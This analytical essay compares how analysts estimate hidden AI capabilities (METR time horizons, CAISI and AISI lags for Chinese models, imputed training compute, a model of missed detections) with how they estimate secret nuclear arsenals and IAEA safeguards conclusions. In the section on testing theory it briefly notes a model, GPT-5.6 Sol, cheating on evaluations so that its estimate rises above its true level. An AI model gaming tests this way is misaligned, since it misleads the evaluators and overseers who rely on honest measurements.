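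*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. An analyst who knows only that a developer's model has a horizon of several days on programming tasks therefore can't tell whether it is good at choosing what to research next.

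### From the released model to the internal one

To estimate an unreleased model's capabilities from a released one, the analyst needs to know how far the developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones and how fast models improve. Outsiders have little evidence about the first. The Riemann proof suggests a lag of at least six weeks, if Alpöge used the same version of Claude throughout. The lag could be longer because Anthropic still had not released the model when he published. It could also be indefinite, because a developer may decide never to release a model.

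METR came closer to measuring the difference when Anthropic gave it deep access for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR's main result, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. thezvi thinks this matters a great deal, because someone who looked only at public models could still describe the record as one jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. But the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

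If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the extrapolation is simple:

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(lag / doubling time)

Suppose a public model has a horizon of 12 hours and the developer's best internal model is two months ahead. On METR's original plot, the horizon doubled about every four months. At that rate, the internal model would have a horizon of 12 × 2^(2/4), or about 17 hours. The table shows how this estimate changes if the analyst has the lag or the rate wrong.

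| Assumed lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 34 hours | 96 hours |

The highest figure is almost six times the lowest, although all four start from the same measurement and none of the assumptions is absurd.

The 12 hours are roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after releasing that model, so the calculation can be compared with a real case. Its answer, 17 hours, fits METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview well. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, reached a much higher figure, 87 hours, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The post converts the jump in the index between the two models into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, and 12 × 2^2.86 is about 87.

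That is above the top of METR's interval, but METR's suite is weakest in this range, so the mismatch doesn't refute the post. A better reason to doubt the figure is that it uses the fast end of the post's own range for the new doubling time, 0.7 to 1.6 months, which gives 2.86 doublings in two months. The slow end would give just under 30 hours. An analyst who compares the release date of one model with the first internal use of the next will also make progress look faster than it was, because Opus 4.6 must have existed inside Anthropic for some time before its release.

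Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's horizon, including those based on Epoch's index, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail, so his objection is weakest for the company whose unreleased models are most discussed. Still, his argument suggests that an extrapolated horizon should be treated only as a forecast of test performance.

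### Chinese models and months behind the frontier

Analysts use the same kind of reasoning to compare countries, as when they say "China is eight months behind". CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, can measure many Chinese models thoroughly because the developers publish the weights. CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers, without needing the developer's permission.

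CAISI turns the results into one number per model with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half.

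CAISI estimates the gap between the leading American and Chinese models in months by drawing a trend line through each group and measuring how far apart in time the lines are. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap was about eight months, and the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Comparable US models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
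| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | cyber | Opus 4.6; between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI did not state a lag for GLM-5.2, and the two figures in the table are the time between release dates. The AISI result comes from 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes AISI as saying the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Clark adds that the gap is somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps.

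Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI both tested it within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, reports their newest joint test, which covers two tasks but gives no lag in months. In one task, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

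The other task is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its average is the better guide to its reliability, but the one success sets the lower bound on what it can do. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and its builders had included a route for the attacker to find.

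The institutes call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. Scores also vary slightly between measurements. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

#### Why the lag depends on the tests

DeepSeek's own evaluations put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, mainly because it used different tests. On competition maths, the two countries' models are nearly level, and most score above 90%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. Developers also can't train on tests they have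 never seen. However, outsiders can't inspect PortBench to see whether it is a fair test.

A single ability score also hides large differences between subjects. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on one set of maths problems (97.8% against 95.0%, within the margin of error) and far worse on ExploitBench (21.4% against 57.2%). A reader who wants to know about cyberattacks should use the lag for cyber instead of the overall lag.

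Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put it at just 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure came from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leading American one 65, a gap of 28%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives those scores, attributes an estimate of six to seven months to Epoch AI and says the gap could grow to nine. New models came out between the two comparisons, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, but neither percentage measures how long it would take to catch up. Estimates in months can at least be compared over time.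 On its own index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

#### What the lag implies for unreleased Chinese models

All these figures compare released models with released models. If developers in both countries hold back their best work, the gap between their internal models is

internal gap = public gap + US private lag − Chinese private lag

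where the private lag is the time between a developer having a model and releasing it. Suppose that the public gap is eight months. If American companies hold models for three months and Chinese ones for one, the internal gap is ten months. With four months in China and one in the United States, it shrinks to five. A Chinese model that nobody outside has seen could thus be ahead of every published Chinese model and still well behind the American ones.

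The US side of this calculation is hard to estimate, and outsiders know even less about the Chinese side. Publishing weights quickly is not evidence that a company has no better unreleased model. The measured lag is also weak evidence of what a state programme that publishes no models can do.

Chinese developers are less likely to have a large hidden lead if they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their unreleased models would then also depend on what American companies let the public use. American officials accuse some Chinese developers of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has made this charge against Moonshot. Several Chinese laboratories deny the practice, so an analyst can't rely much on this argument.

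### Inferring training compute from test scores

Some analysts estimate a model's training compute from its scores when the developer has published too little to use either of the direct formulas. Epoch AI describes this procedure, which is a form of imputation: filling in a missing value with an estimate derived from known ones.

The first step is to collect models with known training compute and their scores on many tests. For each test, the analyst fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises steeply and flattens out near the top. A simple version is

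score = 1 / (1 + e^−k(log₁₀ C − m))

C is training compute, m is the point at which the curve reaches 50%, and k sets how steep it is. She then takes a model whose compute is unknown and reads the curve in the other direction:

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

With invented values of m = 24 and k = 2, a model that scores 50% gets an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP and one that scores 88% gets about 10²⁵. The method works best in the middle of the curve. A rise from 50% to 51% increases the estimate by about 5%, but a rise from 98% to 99% more than doubles it. This is a good reason to use many tests and to give little weight to those on which the model scores close to 100%.

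Epoch AI then cross-validates the estimates by leaving out some of the scores, fitting the curves again and checking that the estimates are still reasonable. Finally, it considers anything else it knows about the developer's computing resources. If a company could not have had enough chips for the imputed figure, it probably got its score in some other way.

Epoch AI used the method for 11 models when it compared how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere, with data up to 7 January 2025. The 11 included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the most important models of the time, whose developers had not disclosed the compute. Epoch AI considered these estimates more speculative than most of its others and kept them out of its main dataset. It found that compute had grown by about 2.9 times a year for leading Chinese models since late 2021 and by 4.8 times a year for those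 from other countries. Including the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference to this result.

Estimates of training compute imputed from test scores are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because they are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. If a developer achieves a high score with little compute by using better training methods, the imputed figure for compute will be too high. A later study that includes this figure will then wrongly count the model as evidence that high scores go with high compute. Imputation would probably have put GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order by training compute. Epoch AI labels each estimate with its method so that researchers can exclude the imputed ones.

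### A theory of what testing misses

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how far a set of tests can fall short. The model uses illustrative numbers and was not fitted to real test results.

They place an AI system's dangerous capability on a single scale and call the true level y. The tests run in order from mild dangers to severe ones. Testers take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, and the model assumes that a test never detects a danger the system can't produce. The estimate is therefore always at or below the truth. How far below depends on the test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the tests detect capability around level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

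F(x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between x and the true level. If that range contains many good tests, they are unlikely to all miss, so F(x) is small.

If the sensitivity r is the same everywhere, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/r on average when y is well above zero. The shortfall is half a unit when r is 2 and two units when r is 0.5. More tests of the same kind reduce this systematic error, called bias, but never eliminate it.

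The second result concerns thresholds. Say that a regulator wants to know when a system passes level 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chance that the tests have revealed this by the time the system reaches level y is

1 − e^−r(y − 5)

At level 6, the tests detect the crossing 86% of the time with a sensitivity of 2 and 39% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.5. By level 10, even the less sensitive tests miss it only 8% of the time.

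This fairly comfortable result disappears if the testers run out of hard tests. In the authors' model, if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set of tests has a 41% chance of never revealing that the system passed level 5, and the stronger set has a 9% chance. Both sets are equally poor at level 8 and miss a threshold there about 82% of the time. The bias also grows. For a system at level 10, the weaker set's average estimate falls from 8.0 to about 5.4. With no tests above level 6, the estimate could never exceed 6, and every further advance would increase the error by the same amount.

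METR's old suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so it looks much like the case with low sensitivity at the top capability levels. Moving all the tests to those levels would not fix this, because testers could not then track the system's progress toward them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing effort between severe dangers and levels just above the current estimate.

The assumptions behind these formulas limit their use. Real capabilities don't lie on one scale, as GLM-5.2's results in maths and hacking show. Cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's can push an estimate above the true level, which the formulas don't allow for. Nobody can measure r(u) directly, since that would require systems whose true level the testers already knew. If outsiders cannot run a model, their sensitivity is zero at every level, and the formula gives an estimate of zero with certainty when the analyst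 ought to write "undetermined".

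## How nuclear analysts estimate secret programmes

Nuclear analysts can't test what they rate either, because no government lets outsiders test its warheads. They publish estimates anyway, and have done so for long enough that historians can check some older ones against declassified archives. Four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write the best-known public count, the Nuclear Notebook, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1987.

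### Counting warheads in China

China has never disclosed the size of its nuclear arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate it at about 620 warheads. They use government statements, declassified documents, military parades, press and think-tank reports, and commercial satellite images. Because each source is incomplete, they check every data point against several others and, where they can, ask officials in private.

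A satellite can't see a warhead, and China probably stores nearly all of its warheads away from the missiles. The analysts therefore count launchers and work from there. In outline:

warheads ≈ Σ (launchers × share with a nuclear missile × warheads per missile) + warheads made for launchers not yet in service

Launchers are the easiest part to estimate. The Chinese military builds its bases to standard layouts, which helps analysts recognise them from above. Kristensen and colleagues count roughly 775 launchers for land-based missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, including 475 for missiles that can reach the continental United States.

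The share of launchers with a nuclear mission is harder to estimate. China's DF-26, a regional missile, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Pentagon counted 300 launchers for missiles of this range in 2025, 50 more than a year earlier, according to table notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). That count doesn't show how many of the launchers have a nuclear mission. Kristensen and colleagues assign about 100 warheads to all of China's regional missiles and call that number very uncertain.

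The largest doubt concerns 320 silos that China has been building since 2020 in three desert fields. Satellite images show how many silos there are, but not what is in them. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several companies and found no widespread loading, though they add that China may have done it unobserved. They did see covers over more than 30 silos in the spring of 2024, but these were too low for crews to load a missile underneath. The covers were more likely for repairs, because US intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't open properly.

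The silos matter because the Pentagon puts China's stockpile above 600 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues can reach that figure from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those, their count would be as low as 460. They estimate 620, assuming that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still fielding.

Their total therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's, so "more than 600" from one and "about 620" from the other are not independent counts. The yearbook tables of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, are not an independent check either, because they summarise findings that their authors first published in the Notebook. Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn that reports that build on one another's estimates can turn into an echo chamber. The three estimates of chip smuggling have the same weakness.

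#### Fissile material as a ceiling

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium provide a separate check, because China can't build a warhead without them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could be enough for around 1,000 warheads.

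That ceiling depends on how much plutonium each warhead uses, which outsiders don't know. If 1,000 warheads share 2,900 kilograms equally, each gets 2.9 kilograms. If Chinese designs needed 4 kilograms, which is only an assumption here, the same stock would be enough for 725. Outsiders can still rule out much larger arsenals, since 3,000 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each would take three times the estimated stock.

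The ceiling could also rise because China is building two reactors at Xiapu. By some estimates, they could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for another 80 to 115 warheads at the weights used above. China says the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts call reactors of this type a very inefficient source of weapons plutonium. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 2017, so outsiders have lost one way of checking.

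#### How the authors state their confidence

Kristensen and colleagues rank their confidence by country. They trust their figures for the United States, Britain, France and Russia most, then those for China, and then those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea, where they have the least information. For Russia, they could use data from New START, a treaty with the United States that limited long-range weapons. They combined these data with satellite images and generals' remarks to estimate that Russia had about 892 warheads deployed on land-based long-range missiles, according to table notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

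This ranking shows which countries' numbers are more solid, but not whether 620 could be wrong by 50 or by 300, which a 90% interval would show. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) publish a world total of approximately 12,187 warheads. That figure looks far more exact than it can be, because it is a sum of national estimates, and the doubt about China's silos alone could change it by 160.

### What inspectors may conclude

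The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, which gives it access that satellite analysts lack. Its access in each state depends on the agreements that state has signed, and the agency limits its conclusions accordingly.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors verify the declaration. In 1991, after about 20 years of these inspections, the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Until then, it had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, although it had the legal authority to look for undeclared material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places.

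The table below combines the rules in the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* with the IAEA's published count of states in each group in 2024.

| Access granted | Permitted conclusion | States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| The same, evaluation still under way | declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
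| Comprehensive agreement only | declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | the items covered remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary offer by the five recognised nuclear powers | material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 |
| Outdated protocol for small quantities | none | 15 |

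The rule depends on the difference between "all" and "declared" nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that without the Additional Protocol, the agency can't give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. It still looks for signs of them and would report any it found. Inspectors with limited access can therefore conclude that a state is hiding something, but they can't rule it out.

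The agency gives a state that has signed the Additional Protocol the stronger conclusion only after comparing the state's declarations with inspection results, open sources and information from third parties, and resolving every inconsistency. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had the stronger conclusion for 2025 and 63 were waiting for it.

The 15 states without a conclusion show how a change in the rule can change a state's rating even when the state itself hasn't changed. States with little or no nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended most safeguards procedures. Under its original 1974 text, they didn't have to submit an initial inventory, and the agency gave up its right to verify on site. The board recognised this as a weakness in 2005, but the agency kept drawing conclusions for such states, and for 2023 it drew one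 for each of the 189 states under safeguards. For 2024 it drew conclusions for only 175 of 190, because it had decided that it could no longer do so for states that still used the old text.

The agency can withhold a conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything. Ukraine has both agreements, but because of the war inspectors can't verify some of the material it had declared. The agency therefore could not draw the stronger conclusion for 2025, although the European Union notes that the agency found no sign of a proliferation concern. For several Iranian facilities, the agency could draw no conclusion at all about previously declared material, which the European Union blames on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. The reason has to accompany the mark, because an official who saw only which conclusions were missing would not learn that Ukraine was unable to provide access and Iran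 was unwilling.

### A score from partial indicators

Most countries have no nuclear warheads to count, but some could build one much sooner than others. *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) treats having a weapons programme and possessing weapons as separate stages. A yes or no for each stage still puts very different programmes in the same category.

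Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, estimate a continuous quantity, nuclear proficiency. Nobody can observe it directly, so they infer it from what states have visibly done. They object to earlier measures that combine indicators as if each were equally informative and free of error. Their alternative uses item response theory, the method with which CAISI compares AI models, but with states in place of models and nuclear activities in place of test tasks. In a common version, a state with proficiency θ has carried out an activity of difficulty δ with probability

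p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − δ))

The only addition to CAISI's formula is the parameter *a*, which measures how well the activity separates proficient states from the rest. When *a* is low, the activity is a noisy indicator because states with little proficiency carry it out almost as often as proficient ones.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the method produces a score and its uncertainty. Suppose proficiency has five levels, from −2 to 2, and the analyst starts with the probabilities in the second column. She knows only that one state has a nuclear power plant (a = 0.5, δ = 0) and another has an enrichment plant (a = 2, δ = 1).

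| Level | Before any evidence | State with a power plant | State with an enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 3% | under 1% |
| −1 | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 56% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 20% |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For level 1 and the enrichment plant, the rule divides 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 by 0.221, the sum over all levels, to give 56%. An index that added up facilities would give each state one point. Here their average scores differ clearly. Each column also shows how widely the true level might vary, and the power plant hardly narrows that range.

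The method does not correct for an activity that a state has hidden. In the example, the state with the power plant has a 38% chance of being at level 1 or 2 when the analyst leaves enrichment blank. If she records "no enrichment plant" because nobody has found one, the chance falls to 23%.

Researchers estimate the scores, the difficulties and the values of a together from the data. Smith and Spaniel report that their scores fit what scholars already know about nuclear proficiency. They also revisit earlier results to show how to account for measurement error. A similar index of AI developers would be based on fewer cases, and its indicators would soon be out of date, because a hard test for AI models can become easy within a year or two, whereas enriching uranium has stayed difficult for decades.

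### How often the estimates were wrong

Researchers disagree even about whether past estimates tended to be too high or too low. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparative study of three countries' intelligence services, cites earlier work that found mostly overestimates in American forecasts. A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, found that underestimates of nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on US estimates, describes an uneven record with errors in both directions.

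Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. An analyst who predicts which states will seek a bomb may treat the ability to build one as a sign of intent, and so predict too many nuclear powers. An analyst who judges how far a known programme has progressed will tend to miss the parts the state has hidden. The count in Good Authority concerns progress, and the author treats the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as an exception. But one of the examples, the CIA's failure to warn that the Soviet Union was placing missiles in Cuba in 1962, is about deployment. Inquiries and journalists investigate failures and seldom report on routine work that turned out right, so a list of famous mistakes can't give an error rate. For the same reason, the author suspects that large errors are rare.

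British assessments of India show that even a single estimate can be hard to score. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares them with American and West German ones, using declassified documents from the 1960s to the 1980s. In 1963 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, judged that India had probably not committed itself to nuclear weapons but was keeping the possibility in mind. The study rates this judgement as accurate. In 1965 the committee said India could produce a weapon within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which was an overestimate.

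The committee then erred in the other direction. In a 1969 report, it predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first device in May 1974, five years and four months after the report. The forecast was correct as worded, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised. Later in 1969 the committee promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test, while noting that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. It gave no such warning in 1974. Its last assessment before the test, in December 1973, was much better. The committee said that India was well placed to test a device and might develop "peaceful" explosives, which would imply that it could make military ones too.

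The same committee's estimates were too high in 1965 and too low in 1969, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected them. The study finds that analysts did not habitually exaggerate the programmes of the two target countries, India and Argentina, except where they expected an arms race. It also finds that more information about a state's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate. One reason in India's case is that the government formally restarted work on nuclear devices only in 1972, so even an excellent source in New Delhi could not have reported that decision in 1969. Two countries are a small sample, though, and the study can use only the records that governments have kept and released.

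American projections for China have a longer published record, which Kristensen and colleagues summarise.

| Year of projection | Projected warheads | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | more than 800 by 1994 | low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s in 2020 |
| 2021 | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | about 620 in 2026 |
| 2022 | about 1,500 by 2035 | absent from Pentagon reports since 2023 |

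The early projections were far too high. Independent analysts also had trouble. The Federation of American Scientists once reported that China's stockpile seemed to be only half as large as previously thought, at some 200 warheads. Yet in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes him to argue that the Pentagon has a bad record of estimating the growth of China's arsenal. Cotton's claim can't be true of the 1984 and 1999 projections, but by the Pentagon's own figures the stockpile did grow very fast after 2020.

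Those figures also make it hard to judge how accurate such estimates are. Historians can compare an assessment of India with what later became known, but they can compare an old estimate for China only with a newer one, which may also be wrong.

Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon made its recent projections of China's arsenal by extending the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. The published figures fit this reasonably well. The arsenal grew from the low 200s to just over 500, or about 75 warheads a year, and continuing at that rate gives roughly 1,025 by 2030 and 1,400 by 2035. The Pentagon has since reported slower production but still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China would have to add about 95 a year to go from 620 in 2026 to 1,000 in 2030.

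### What carries over to AI

Chips and electricity, like fissile material, are physical, costly and hard to do without, and outsiders can partly count them. But satellite images show the silos at Yumen without showing how many hold missiles, and Huawei's buildings at Horinger without showing how many racks are full. In both cases analysts have to assume how much of the visible space is in use, and that assumption changes the estimated total by a quarter or more.

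The ceiling is much weaker for AI. Plutonium in one warhead isn't available for another, but a developer can train one model on its chips and then a better one on the same chips. Chips limit the size of a training run, but not how many models a developer can accumulate. The capability a given amount of material yields also varies more. Assuming 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead instead of 2.9 lowers China's maximum number of warheads by about a quarter. Better training methods can lower the compute needed for a given result by far more.

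Model weights, unlike warheads, can also be copied. A thief who copies them can run the model on as many chips as are available, and the owner still has the original. A count of training chips would not reveal the theft.

A nuclear test can also reveal a programme's progress. India's test in May 1974 showed that it could set off a nuclear explosion. AI development has no equivalent, since a successful training run looks the same from outside as a failed one. Outsiders learned of the Riemann proof because Alpöge chose to publish it. The closest thing to an involuntary signal is an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

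Nuclear tests are less reliable signals than this contrast implies. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the test ban had detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur site that day, but they were too weak for it to establish the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring centre, could not rule out a small earthquake. AI analysts also have the great advantage that developers sell their products. CAISI can run a Chinese model on its own servers, but FAS analysts cannot examine a Chinese warhead.

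Civilian and military work are hard to tell apart in both fields. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and the Xiapu reactors could support either civilian power or warhead production. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and very high enrichment has few civilian uses. A data centre, by contrast, can serve office workers in the morning and run military planning software in the afternoon on the same chips, and perhaps with the same model.

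The IAEA's rule applies to AI better than the counting methods because it doesn't depend on any property of uranium. A rating body could require its analysts to record what access they had and allow only the statements that access supports. Someone who ran a published model could report on that model. Someone with deep access to a developer, as METR had at Anthropic, could say something about its internal models. An analyst with only public sources could report signs of a stronger hidden model, but could never report that there was none. The main obstacle is that outside analysts have no list of a developer's models comparable to the inventory that a state under comprehensive safeguards gives the IAEA to check.

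The record of errors is harder to apply to AI. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found exaggerated estimates where analysts expected a race, and American and Chinese analysts widely expect one in AI. The count in Good Authority suggests the opposite error, underestimating the progress of programmes that already exist. Neither finding justifies a standard correction to an AI estimate, but an analyst could use both to check her reasoning. If her estimate is high mainly because she believes a rival must be keeping up, she should look for evidence that doesn't depend on that belief.

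Finally, nuclear forces change slowly enough for occasional estimates to remain useful. The Notebook's last two editions on China appeared sixteen months apart, in March 2025 and July 2026. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow sixteenfold over that period, so a rating of an AI developer published on the same schedule would be out of date for most of the time until the next one.

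## What silence and failed searches show

Most searches for a hidden AI programme will find nothing, whether or not the programme exists. Developers and states also leave many questions unanswered. Analysts have to decide whether a failed search or an unanswered question should change a rating, and by how much.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that a state is secretly training a leading AI model, and she searches satellite images for the data centre. If the programme exists, she finds the data centre with probability d, the detection rate. If it doesn't, she finds nothing, assuming she never mistakes another building for the data centre.

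She can come back empty-handed in two ways. Either the programme exists and she missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no programme, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Say that p is 20%. If the search would find four out of five such programmes, then

0.20 × 0.20 / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.84 ≈ 5%

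If it would find only 30% of them, then

0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15%

Two analysts with the same initial suspicion and the same empty images can reach probabilities that differ by a factor of three if they assume different detection rates. With a detection rate of 25%, Epoch AI's median guess for smuggled chips, the probability after the failed search is just under 16%.

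Allowing for false alarms barely changes the estimated probability of a programme after a search finds nothing. If the analyst would wrongly flag something 5% of the time when there is no programme, the first answer rises from 4.8% to 5.0%.

The detection rate also depends on how much the actor is hiding. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes a hypothetical country with 100 tons of plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons either way. If the country left 0.4 tons out of its declaration, it would have a 94% chance of escaping statistical detection. The other rows in this table are calculated from the same bell curve, and each assumes a 20% initial probability that the country is hiding the amount in that row.

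| Amount hidden | Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tons | 6% | 19% |
| 2 tons | 50% | 11% |
| 4 tons | 98% | under 1% |

The same clean audit nearly rules out 4 tons but is almost no evidence against 0.4 tons, which would be enough for 100 weapons at 4 kilograms each. "We found no hidden programme" therefore means little unless the analyst also says how large a programme she could have found.

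A failed search is also stronger evidence that an actor isn't making something than that it isn't storing it. The National Research Council thinks observers would probably discover secret nuclear production over time, since a reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city. Finished weapons are far easier to hide, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds. Similarly, a failed search for data centres is some evidence that a state isn't training a leading AI model, but hardly any evidence that it hasn't stolen the weights of one.

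### Several searches with the same blind spot

Several failed searches should lower the probability more than one does. How much more depends on whether the searches would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each search has a detection rate of 50% and the analyst again starts at a probability of 20%.

| Failed searches | Each misses at random | All miss the same half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
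| 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11% |

In the middle column, each search has a fresh chance of finding what the earlier ones missed. In the last column, every search would find one kind of programme and miss the other, so the analyst learns nothing after the first search.

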